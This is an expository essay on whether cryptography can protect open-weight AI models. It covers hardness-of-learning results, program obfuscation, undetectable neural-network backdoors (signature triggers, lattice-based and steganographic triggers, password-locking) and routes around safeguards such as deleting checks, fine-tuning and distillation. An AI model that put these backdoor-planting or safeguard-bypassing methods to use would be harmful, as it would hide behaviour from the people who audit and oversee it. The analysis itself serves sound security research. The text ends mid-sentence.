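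| 2021 | Three hidden layers, Gaussian inputs | Every efficient algorithm | A simple type of pseudorandom generator exists |
| 2022 | Two hidden layers, Gaussian inputs | Every statistical-query algorithm | None |
| 2022 | Two hidden layers, Gaussian inputs | Every efficient algorithm | Learning with rounding, a relative of learning with errors, is hard |
| 2022 | Some larger fixed number of layers, Gaussian inputs | Every efficient algorithm, even one that chooses its own inputs | Either of two standard cryptographic problems is hard |

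The rows with no assumption are proved outright, but they don't cover stochastic gradient descent, the method developers usually use, which trains on small batches of examples. Goel and colleagues explain that its basic version, which uses one example at a time, is not a statistical-query algorithm. Someone who designs the network and its starting weights can make this version imitate any efficient learning algorithm, presumably including Gaussian elimination. An unconditional proof that this training fails would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody knows how to do.

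Researchers have since extended the list. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, under another lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn networks with a single hidden layer from slightly noisy labels. Large gaps remain. A halfspace is a rule that outputs yes when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, reports that nobody knows whether there is an efficient way to learn even a rule that outputs yes only when two halfspaces both do.

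### Why a dangerous capability is not a cipher

These proofs use two-layer networks that were built to be as hard to learn as a cipher. Networks of the same size that recognize handwriting belong to the same classes, and people train them without difficulty. The proofs therefore don't show that a model with a hundred layers is protected by its size. Song (2024) proves a similar result for image generators in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, and leaves open which assumptions about real data would rule out the hard cases.

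In the proofs, the designer also picks the function that the learner must learn, but with a published model the attacker picks it. Someone who wants help with chemistry only needs the model to give useful answers about chemistry, and has no reason to decrypt a function that the developer placed in the network.

The most serious objection concerns capabilities that a model had before its safeguard was added. Suppose a developer trains a model, discovers that it can plan the synthesis of a banned compound, and adds a safeguard before publishing the weights. Gradient descent on obtainable text has already produced this capability, so an attacker with similar text could retrain a model from random weights. No hardness theorem can rule this out, because it has already worked once. The developer can at most make the published weights a bad starting point, which cannot make recovering the capability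 harder than retraining from scratch.

This objection rules out protection like that of a cipher, which all the computers in the world could not break. It does not show that retraining must be cheap. A capability can be learnable in Valiant's sense and still cost $30 million to learn, and an attacker may not have the developer's data.

A developer who filtered the training data from the beginning has given no such demonstration, though another developer's model may have. Human experts also provide some evidence, since chemists learned their subject from books, teachers and experiments. Good teaching can make a hard function easy to learn. Valiant suggested that a teacher could teach complicated concepts by breaking them into simple ones and presenting them in order. Parity becomes easy to learn if each example also shows the running total (odd or even) after every position. The learner then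 only has to check which positions change the total when they contain a 1, and simple averages are enough for that. Textbooks and laboratory protocols contain many intermediate steps of this sort, and an attacker can include them in the fine-tuning data.

All these theorems concern a learner who sees only a function's inputs and outputs, but someone who holds the weights has a program that computes the function and can also read the numbers in between. In an example from Song, the data look like ordinary Gaussian noise but have a hidden pattern in one direction. Under lattice assumptions, no efficient algorithm can detect the pattern, however many samples it requests. Yet an accurate image-generating model of those data would contain internal estimates that reveal the pattern to anyone who can inspect them. If a dangerous function is already in the weights, the difficulty of learning it from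 examples does not protect it. The developer would also have to hide how the program works.

Some information can't be learned through any amount of training. Suppose a developer picks a random 128-bit password and keeps it out of the model and every document an attacker could obtain. Fine-tuning can't recover the password, because nothing the attacker has depends on it. If the attacker can check guesses, finding it takes about 2¹²⁷ of them on average. Without a way to check, even unlimited computing power can't identify the password. Kearns and Valiant make a related point about the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a table of random bits as long as the messages. The table follows no short rule that an eavesdropper could discover.

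This protection requires information that is secret, random, and absent from any data the attacker can get. Passwords and encryption keys can meet all three conditions. A developer could also use such a secret to trigger a function hidden in a network, but that would not stop anyone from training the same function into the network another way. A method for making a pathogen more transmissible does not meet the conditions, even if only one laboratory knows it, because it is a fact about nature that other people can find by experiment. The protection also ends when someone publishes the method.

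## Hiding what a program does: obfuscation from 2001 to 2021

A function that is hard to learn from examples can be easy to read from the program that computes it. To keep such a function secret in published weights, a developer would need obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible. Programmers have long done this informally by scrambling names and adding useless instructions. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) surveys these techniques and concludes that the mainstream ones come with no security guarantee. It describes an attack that used machine learning to recover many of the original names in obfuscated Android apps. White-box cryptography has a similar record. Cryptographers have therefore asked whether obfuscation, like modern ciphers, could rest on proofs and on assumptions that certain problems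 are hard to solve.

### A program that reveals only its answers

Ideally, someone with the obfuscated code would learn no more than someone who can only enter inputs and see outputs, as a customer does with a closed model. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, turned this idea into a definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, which they had first presented in 2001. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original, and it may be larger and slower only by a polynomial factor. For every efficient attacker A there must also be an efficient simulator S such that

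|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

Here C is the original program and O(C) is its obfuscated version. The attacker reads O(C) and answers a yes-or-no question about C, with 1 meaning yes. The simulator answers the same question but can only run C on inputs of its choice. If the two answer yes about equally often for every C, reading the obfuscated code gave the attacker no meaningful advantage. A negligible amount shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of the program's size n.

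Barak and colleagues limited the attacker to answering yes-or-no questions about the program because no obfuscator could satisfy a broader definition for functions that are hard to learn. Anyone who has the obfuscated program, O(C), can output it as a working copy, but nobody can produce a working copy of such a function from black-box access alone.

The definition protects only what the outputs do not already reveal. A black-box user can work out m and b in y = mx + b from two outputs, so the code reveals nothing extra, and Barak and colleagues note that functions of this sort are trivially obfuscatable. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (Ajorian, Lavoie and Tschudin, 2024) misreads the definition when it says that no method can obfuscate this function because two outputs are enough to work out m and b. Since obfuscation leaves outputs unchanged, obfuscating a model that answers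 questions about nerve agents might conceal how it produces the answers, but anyone who asked would still get them.

### Two programs that no method can hide

Barak and colleagues proved that no method can meet this definition for all programs. Their proof starts with two secret strings, α and β, which could each be 128 random bits, and two programs that contain them:

- Program C outputs β if its input is α, and 128 zeros for any other input.
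- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

A person who can only run these programs learns almost nothing. To get anything but zeros from C, they would have to guess α. To get a 1 from D, they would have to submit a program that outputs β on α. Each attempt has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of succeeding. If a program Z that always outputs zeros replaced C, they would almost certainly not notice.

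Someone who has the code can run D on the code of C, and D outputs 1. D outputs 0 on the code of Z, unless β is all zeros. Even thorough scrambling doesn't prevent this, because D only runs C, and scrambling does not change C's outputs. The holder of the code can therefore distinguish C from Z, which a black-box user can't do, so the definition fails.

This argument uses two programs, but a single program can contain both, with one extra input bit to choose between them. A harder problem arises if programs accept only inputs of a fixed length, because the obfuscated C may then be too long to fit in D's input. Barak and colleagues solved this by redesigning D to output α in encrypted form and to perform single logical operations on encrypted bits. The holder can then use D to run C on the encrypted α one operation at a time, without seeing α, and submit the encrypted result. If the result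 decrypts to β, D outputs α.

The new D needs encryption, so the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But an efficient obfuscator would provide a one-way function, so the assumption would hold if such an obfuscator existed. The conclusion that no efficient method works for all programs therefore doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, unlike most results in cryptography.

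For some programs, anyone with any version of the code can reconstruct the entire original, while a black-box user can't predict even one particular bit of it. This is true even for obfuscators that have unlimited computing time, and for those allowed to get each output wrong with a small probability. If factoring is hard, it is also true for some threshold circuits of constant depth, the simplified neural networks that Kearns and Valiant studied, so no method can hide every neural network.

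The proof leaves open whether any particular network can be hidden. Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", and a method might still work for most programs that people care about. Under various assumptions, cryptographers could already hide programs that only check whether an input matches a stored password. A weaker form of hiding might also be possible for every program.

### Making equivalent programs look alike

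Barak and colleagues proposed one such definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. For example, if one program computed (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1, someone with the obfuscated code could not tell which formula the programmer had used.

This is easy with unlimited time but hard to do efficiently. Given unlimited time, the obfuscator can search all programs of the given size and output the first one, in alphabetical order, that computes the same function as the original. Equivalent programs of the same size then have identical obfuscated versions.

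The definition directly covers only programs that compute the same function, but obfuscation that meets it can still hide a message. One way uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. The program has a fixed string t in its code, and on input x it outputs the message if G(x) = t and zeros otherwise.

1. The author picks a secret key s and sets t = G(s). Anyone who has s can get the message.
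2. Suppose the author had used 256 truly random bits for t instead. An attacker who does not know s could not detect the difference, because the outputs of G look random.
3. With a random t, there is almost certainly no input that produces the message, since at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible values of t are outputs of G. The program then computes the same function as one that always outputs zeros. After padding to equal length and obfuscation, the two look alike.

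An attacker without s therefore can't distinguish the original obfuscated program from one that contains no message at all.

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) gave a more intuitive definition. A best-possible obfuscator produces code that leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. The paper proved that the two definitions are equivalent for efficient obfuscators. To see one direction, suppose an attacker has a procedure for extracting some fact from O(C₁), and C₂ is another program for the same function. Anyone who has C₂ can obfuscate it and apply the procedure to O(C₂). Since O(C₂) looks just like O(C₁), the procedure extracts the same fact, so C₂ must already have leaked it.

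Goldwasser and Rothblum state that their definition of best-possible obfuscation gives no absolute guarantee about what stays hidden. For the worst of the programs that Barak and colleagues constructed, every equivalent version reveals the original source code, so even a best-possible obfuscator protects nothing. Nobody knows how much the least revealing version of a large language model would reveal.

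Goldwasser and Rothblum also considered a version whose outputs would be nearly impossible to tell apart even with unlimited computing power. If it existed, the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of problem classes arranged in levels, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider that very unlikely, so obfuscation for general programs almost certainly has to rely on assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve.

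### From a first candidate to well-studied assumptions

Nobody had a plausible way to build an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator until 2013, when Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate. It used multilinear maps, which allow hidden numbers to be multiplied together several times and the result tested for zero. Their argument for its security was heuristic. By 2017, cryptanalysts had subjected the proposed multilinear maps to a "steady stream" of attacks, according to *Lockable Obfuscation* by Goyal, Koppula and Waters. Researchers repaired the constructions, but often relied on new assumptions that few people had tested.

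Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, ended this cycle in 2021. They proved that an efficient obfuscator exists if four older assumptions hold:

- Learning with errors: no efficient method can solve, or even recognize, a system of linear equations in large numbers when every equation is slightly off.
- Learning parity with noise, in a version for large numbers: the same is true when most equations are exact but a few are wrong by a random amount.
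- A very simple pseudorandom generator exists, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- The decision linear assumption: in certain algebraic groups that allow one multiplication of hidden numbers, an attacker who sees disguised versions of x, y, xr and ys can't distinguish a disguised r + s from a disguised random number.

The proof needs a strong form of these assumptions, in which no polynomial-time attacker can beat chance by more than 2^(−λ^ε), where λ sets the size of the secrets and ε is a fixed positive constant. As λ grows, this limit shrinks much faster than a negligible amount has to.

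The main new idea was a way to use one multiplication instead of many. Jain and colleagues hide the generator's input by adding it to the noisy equations of the second assumption. Anyone can then run the generator on the hidden input, but the few wrong equations spoil a few of the outputs. Because these errors are rare, a short list of corrections can fix them, and applying it requires multiplying hidden numbers only in pairs. Groups of the fourth type allow this, and cryptographers have used them for years without the kind of breaks that multilinear maps suffered. In a later survey, Jain, Lin and Sahai report that they have reduced the number of assumptions to three.

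Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a large quantum computer could break the assumption about groups. Rival constructions might resist a quantum attack, but as of 2021 they needed newer and less tested assumptions. The weakness matters for anything a developer publishes permanently, because an attacker without such a computer can save the file and wait for one.

### What it costs to run

The 2021 result shows that obfuscation is possible under reasonable assumptions, but not that it is practical. The definitions only require the overhead to be polynomial, and Xu and colleagues object that an obfuscated program can meet this requirement and still be very large. For example, squaring a program's size counts as polynomial growth, but it would turn a trillion weights into 10²⁴ numbers, which would take up a trillion terabytes at one byte each.

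In 2017 Xu and colleagues judged the methods descended from Garg's candidate too inefficient to use. In 2024 Ajorian and colleagues wrote that running the theoretical constructions on ordinary computers still causes a significant slowdown, and that researchers have left most of the practical details to future engineering work. No measurement of this slowdown for a program of useful size seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so any specific figure would be a guess. Nothing suggests that someone could obfuscate a large language model in this way and still run it.

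Ajorian and colleagues propose a faster alternative that mixes the instructions of several programs together. Their security analysis assumes the attacker can watch the program run but can't change it, and the design relies on a protected processor to scramble memory addresses. Neither condition holds when the attacker has the weights on their own machine.

### A message behind a 128-bit lock

Some programs are easier to hide. In 2017 Goyal and colleagues introduced lockable obfuscation, and Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, independently found nearly the same construction. The author supplies a program P, a message and a lock value α. The obfuscated program behaves as follows on an input x:

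output = the message if P(x) = α, and a rejection otherwise

If the author picks α at random and keeps it secret, an attacker learns only the lengths of P and of the message. The proof assumes only that the standard learning with errors problem is hard.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a program that contains a confidential report. It picks 128 random bits for α, and P simply returns its input, so the program outputs the report only to someone who enters α. An attacker with a million machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would on average need

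2¹²⁷ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ seconds

which is about 5 trillion years. If the laboratory had used eight lowercase letters as its key, there would be only 26⁸, or about 200 billion, possibilities, and one of these machines would get through them all in a fifth of a second. The attacker might of course look for a cleverer method than guessing. The theorem covers those methods too, since any efficient one would also break learning with errors at the sizes the laboratory chose.

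The advantage of lockable obfuscation over an ordinary encrypted file is that it hides the computation P as well as the report. P could contain an encrypted copy of α and try to decrypt it with whatever key the user enters. A user with the right private key would then get the report, and no one else could even find out whom it was for. Goyal and colleagues use this idea to hide the sender and subject of an encrypted email from people who aren't allowed to read it.

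The lock works by cancellation. In the construction of Wichs and Zirdelis, the author turns P into a long series of matrices, two for each step, and the input bits determine which ones the user multiplies. Each output bit of P leads to one of two final values, which the author chooses so that the values for the correct bits add up to zero. In a toy version with a three-bit lock, 101, and arithmetic that wraps around at 97, the values for the correct bits might be 20, 31 and 46, which add up to 97, or zero. If the last bit is wrong, its value might be 73, and the total wraps around to 27. In the real scheme, secret multipliers and small errors disguise these values, so the user can recognize a total near zero but can't see which bits were wrong.

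This does not contradict the impossibility proof. Each of the two programs in that proof fits the pattern of lockable obfuscation: C compares its input with α, and D runs a program and compares the result with β. A developer could hide either one, but not both at once, because an attacker could use each to unlock the other. The lock value must be unpredictable given everything else the attacker has. Kluczniak's definition in *Lockable Obfuscation from Circularly Insecure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* requires the lock to have high entropy even for someone who knows P. Wichs and Zirdelis point out that the scheme offers no meaningful security against anyone who can predict the lock value.

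### What the holder can still do

All these definitions limit only what someone can learn from a piece of code. The holder can still copy the code, run it inside another program, or add new code next to it.

The holder could also use an obfuscator to remove a watermark, a mark that a developer puts in a program to trace copies. Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would remove any watermark that leaves the program's outputs unchanged. A marked copy and an unmarked copy of equal length compute the same function, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable, even with the developer's detection program. A mark that changes the output on some secret input might survive.

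Suppose a developer leaves a model's knowledge of chemistry in ordinary weights and adds an obfuscated check that requires a key before the model answers. Someone who holds the weights can delete the check without understanding it and run the rest of the model, just as they can delete the call to a filter. Obfuscation is therefore useful only if it covers the capability itself.

A developer might therefore put the chemistry knowledge inside the locked program and remove it from the rest of the model. Opening the lock without the key could then take trillions of years. But someone who holds the weights can avoid the lock by fine-tuning the rest of the model on chemistry texts or downloading a different model, so a stronger lock would not make the knowledge harder to obtain.

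Obfuscating the entire model would make ordinary fine-tuning harder, since the holder could no longer usefully read or adjust individual weights. It would also remove much of what researchers and businesses want from open weights. Even if the obfuscated model were a perfect black box, the holder could ask it unlimited questions in private and train another model on the answers. A company that sells access to a closed model can at least watch for customers who do this.

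## Cryptographic locks inside neural networks, 2022 to 2026

A neural network is a program, so in principle a developer can hide things in it as cryptographers hide things in other programs. Since 2022, researchers have shown that whoever trains a network can plant behavior in it that no efficient test will find, in some cases even a test that reads every weight. Most of this research is about a dishonest developer who adds behavior that the user would want to remove. A developer who hopes to lock up a dangerous capability with the same methods must instead stop the user from adding behavior that the developer left out.

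### A planted behavior that no efficient test finds

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs. But the company could sell approvals, because it has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount.

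Under their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether an honest or a dishonest training procedure produced a given model. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also has all the weights, as a weight holder does.

One construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. A dishonest trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original model and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer.

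This backdoor works for any model, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Without the private key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree, even given the weights. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make a new one. However, someone who reads the weights may well notice the part that checks for triggers, so the backdoor is undetectable only to someone with black-box access.

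Another of their constructions meets the white-box definition, but only for a simple type of network. It has one hidden layer with random weights that training never changes, and each hidden unit takes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution that looks like a bell curve but has a hidden pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle in every unit by almost exactly an odd number of half turns. Since

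cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

every unit's output changes sign, and the model's "no" becomes a "yes". The training data and the rest of the procedure are completely honest. An efficient algorithm that could recognize the altered weights would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The drawback for the trainer is that anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and get the key.

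### A network that gradient descent leaves unchanged

The bank might skip the search for a backdoor and train the model a little more, hoping to disrupt anything hidden in it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. They showed how to turn any network into one roughly three times larger that gives the same answers and that gradient descent does not change, whatever the data or loss function.

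The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Suppose the old network's answer to some input is yes, which counts as 1. The final unit adds up the three answers and compares the total with 1.5:

1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is more than 1.5, so the answer is yes

Now change a single weight in one copy, by any amount. At worst that copy's answer flips to 0, the total falls to 2, and the answer is still yes. A small change to a weight in the final unit makes no difference either. So no weight affects the output when it changes slightly on its own, ∂L/∂w is zero for every weight, and the update rule becomes

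new w = old w − η × 0 = old w

After a million steps the network is exactly what it was.

Gradient descent fails here because it calculates the change to each weight as if that weight alone would change. The person running it can instead change two copies at once and outvote the third, or keep one copy, discard the others and train what is left in the usual way. They can also train a new network on the old one's answers. Parity functions had the same weakness, since they defeat learners that rely on averages but not someone who solves the equations. The theorem is alarming for the customer Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind, who runs some routine extra training and suspects nothing. It was not meant to cover an opponent who examines the network and picks another method.

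This result is hard to use as a safeguard for two more reasons. The proof relies on units that output only 0 or 1, while a language model produces graded probabilities, which a small change to one weight can shift slightly. And a law firm that wants to fine-tune a model on contracts has no use for a network that gradient descent can't change.

The signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning without this side effect. Ordinary inputs don't contain valid signatures, so the checker stays off during training, and in most natural designs its weights then receive no updates. The rest of the model trains normally. This helps a dishonest trainer preserve the backdoor, but it would not help a developer keep a capability out of the model, because the weight holder can still teach the rest of the model that capability.

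Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to neutralize a hidden backdoor without finding it, by averaging the model's answers over several slightly noisy versions of each input. If the noise is large compared with the change the key makes to the input, the trigger stops working. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

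### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. Goldwasser's group had considered obfuscation for this but concluded that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation were too weak by themselves. One difficulty is that an obfuscated network would look nothing like one straight from training, so a tester would know at once that something was odd.

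Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest developers also obfuscate their networks, to protect trade secrets and private training data, so obfuscation alone isn't evidence of a backdoor. A tester has to distinguish an obfuscated network with a backdoor from one without. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient tester can do this, even with all the weights. Seeing examples of triggered inputs also doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

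Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the idea to language models. A trainer can change a number in a loan application very slightly, but can't do that to a word, so they hide the trigger in the text using steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking material. The result therefore also assumes that a suitable steganographic method is available. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The honest developers in their theorem are hypothetical too, because nobody seems able to obfuscate a large language model and still run it.

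### When a user can catch the trigger

A user who can't find a backdoor by studying the model might still recognize the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, all at the Alignment Research Center at the time of the work, studied this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs.
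2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The random draw is important. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, hiding it would be too easy.

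If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances depend on how flexible the class of possible functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no. The defender wins almost every time if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. It collects a small sample of the function's own answers and learns from them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It then repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote contradicts the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. The samples seldom contain altered answers. If the attacker changed one answer in a million and each sample has 1,000 inputs, about 99.9% of the samples contain no altered answers.

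The same method works in feasible time for every class that is efficiently learnable in Valiant's sense. Learning isn't always necessary. For decision trees, which reach an answer through yes-or-no questions, the defender can check whether an input led to an unusually long series of questions, at least when all inputs are equally likely.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for the class of all polynomial-size programs, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip, again assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and the altered one reverses its answer on the trigger. Obfuscation hides this change, and because the answers look random, the defender can't predict the correct one from a pattern.

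Nobody has shown where a trained language model falls between these extremes. But the defense works by relearning the function from its answers, and a model acquired its useful abilities by learning. The undefendable example is a function designed to have no learnable pattern, and knowledge of chemistry is unlikely to resemble it.

### Undetectable with unlimited computing power

All the white-box results so far assume that the tester has limited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that assumption for one class of deep networks. The versions of these networks with and without a backdoor are so close statistically that no tester can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

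The networks must meet three conditions. The first layer has random weights that training never changes, and it compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is less than n. In the later layers, a small change in the input can't produce a very large change in the output, nor can a large change produce a very small one. Finally, the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph.

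The backdoor is a secret list z of n values, each +1 or −1, which the first layer A turns into almost nothing. Adding it to any input x therefore has hardly any effect on what the rest of the network receives:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

A dishonest trainer can produce two clearly different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Honestly generated random layers of this kind almost always have such pairs too, which is why the backdoor leaves so little trace. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing such a pair. Finding one from the weights alone is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard.

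Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a hidden backdoor is of little use if people can fool the model without the key. In the 2022 cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than those made with it. In Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction, the key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m. They suggest that an honest developer could use this construction to prove who trained a model.

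Bogdanov and colleagues also ran a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed n = 784 pixels to m = 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, and the network rated an altered picture of a boot as closer to the original than a picture of another boot. The theorem limits a tester's advantage to roughly √(m/n), which is 0.57 here if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. They leave the exact figure to future work. A limit of 0.57 is too large to guarantee much, and the guarantee becomes strong only when n is far larger than m.

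This is probably the most complete concealment anyone has proved for a deep network, but it does not protect against changes to the network. The theorem requires the first layer to stay fixed, and someone who holds the weights can retrain or replace that layer.

### Passwords learned in training

It is much easier to train a language model to use an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models in 2024 and found that a little fine-tuning restored the ability without the password.

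Password-locking trains a model on examples with and without a password, which teaches it when to use an ability that is still present in its ordinary weights. Unlike encryption, this creates no computationally hard problem that an attacker must solve to recover the ability. As with refusal training, fine-tuning can teach the model a new rule about when to use the ability, and a few examples may be enough because the model does not have to relearn the ability itself.

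### Locking up a dangerous capability

A developer might want to give vetted laboratories access to a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, while everyone else who downloads the model gets a version without it. A real lock would require anyone else holding the weights to solve a computationally hard problem to recover that knowledge. The developer has to decide what to encrypt.

The least demanding option is to check each user's credentials and leave the capability itself unencrypted. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes such a scheme for image classifiers. Authorized users have a signing key, and anyone without a valid signature gets the signature checker's output instead of the classifier's prediction. Ngo and colleagues prove guarantees against people who can only query the model, but the checker is a separate block, so someone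 who holds the weights can delete it like any other added check.

The developer could instead put the dangerous knowledge in a separate set of added weights, like those that LoRA trains, and encrypt them before publishing. Ordinary encryption is enough for this and adds almost no computation, since a laboratory decrypts the weights once and then runs the model at about its normal speed. But the laboratory then has readable weights, which one careless or dishonest employee can leak online.

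To prevent that, the program would have to use the hidden weights without revealing them, which requires obfuscation or sealed hardware. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the obfuscation-based backdoor constructions inefficient and far from practical.

All of these designs have a problem with keys. If every laboratory has the same key, a single leak permanently unlocks every copy of the model. Separate keys would help to identify the source of a leak, and Ngo and colleagues propose something similar for tracing users who share a model without permission. But by the time the developer has traced a leak, others already have access to the capability. If nobody has a key, keeping the locked file is no more useful than deleting it.

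Nor does any lock stop the weight holder from going around it and training the missing part anew, so the recovery cost is the smallest of four amounts:

recovery cost = min(breaking the lock, obtaining a key, training the missing part, rebuilding the whole model)

In an invented example, breaking the lock would take longer than the age of the universe. Bribing someone for a key would cost $200,000, fine-tuning the published part of the model on suitable texts would cost $40,000, and building an equivalent model would cost $30 million. The recovery cost is the lowest of these costs, $40,000. If the developer had deleted the dangerous part and published only the rest, an attacker could no longer break the lock or buy a key, but the recovery cost would still be $40,000.

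A lock can never protect a capability better than leaving it out of the same model would. It can protect it less well, because keys leak and someone who saves the encrypted file can wait for better attacks. A lock does let vetted users have the capability without a separate release, but a developer could also give it to them by sending the added weights privately or providing access to a closed model.

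The developer would also have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the published part through training, and cryptography does not help with that. If traces remain, as they have after most attempts at unlearning, the weight holder can recover the knowledge with a little fine-tuning, without breaking the lock.

None of the 2022–2026 cryptographic constructions described above is a lock of this kind for a language model. Ngo and colleagues mention two earlier works that put cryptographic backdoors into language models, but a backdoor adds a behavior for whoever has the key and doesn't stop anyone else from training the model. Someone may have built a working lock, or may yet build one, but it would still leave the $40,000 route open. The developer could close that route only by making the missing part more expensive to train.

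## Retraining and rebuilding: the argument from cost, 2022 to 2024

A developer who has kept a dangerous subject out of a model wants to make it as expensive as possible to train that subject back in. The cost of rebuilding the model limits how expensive this can get, because an attacker can always rebuild instead of using the safeguarded weights.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for this limit has three premises:

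1. Known training methods can teach a model the capability.
2. The attacker can get the data that this training requires.
3. The attacker can pay for the data, the computing and the skilled work.

If all three hold, the attacker can ignore the safeguarded weights and train a new model from random initial weights. The safeguard is a property of one file of weights, so even an ingenious safeguard has no effect on a model that contains none of those weights.

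This argument applies to every safeguard, and people who design safeguards accept it. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, tried to make published models costly to fine-tune. If a budget would cover pretraining an equivalent model, they write, "no defense can withstand an attacker at that budget", so they consider only attackers with far less to spend. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) leaves out attackers who can spend a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, because such attackers "could train their own model without safeguards".

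### The cheapest of three routes

An attacker can start from the safeguarded weights, from some other model that is already available, or from nothing, and will presumably choose whichever costs least:

recovery cost = min(using the safeguarded weights, adapting another model, training a new one)

The developer has no control over the second route. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, faced this problem when they trained an image-editing model to spoil its edits of any picture that carries a faint protective pattern, which artists can add before they publish their work. They had to assume that attackers can't get unprotected copies of the parts they had modified, since anyone with those copies could swap them in and restore the original model without any training. That assumption is false for their test model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, because its original weights are public.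 It could be true for a company that publishes only a protected version, but a competitor's model may serve an attacker just as well.

On the third route, the new model needs only the harmful skill, so it may cost less than the developer's model. A small specialized model may be enough to predict which molecules are poisonous, for example. The saving is probably much smaller for an attacker who wants a patient adviser to guide a novice through laboratory work, because that model has to understand ordinary language and a good deal of science, and much of the cost of pretraining goes into such abilities. The cost of the developer's model is therefore an upper limit on the cost of training a new one, and the actual cost is sometimes far lower.

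### Copying a model through its answers

Sakamoto and colleagues took a step toward models that can be published but not trained any further. They replaced parts of a model with much deeper stacks of thin layers that compute nearly the same thing. A computer that is only running the model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a computer training it has to keep them, so the extra layers greatly increase the memory needed for training. This makes fine-tuning more expensive on every subject, including harmless ones.

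Even a perfect version of this lock could be bypassed, because the model still has to answer questions and its answers can be used to train another model. This is called distillation. An attacker collects prompts, records the responses of the first model (the teacher) and trains the second (the student) to produce the same responses. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain that this data is so useful because the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token carry more information than the single correct token, and because the student can learn how to break a problem into steps when the teacher writes out its reasoning. According to *The Distillation Game* (2026), an attacker can in principle build a training set from any interface that reveals what a model can do.

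*OML* (2024), a proposal for letting owners control and charge for models they distribute, gives a formula for the cost of copying one:

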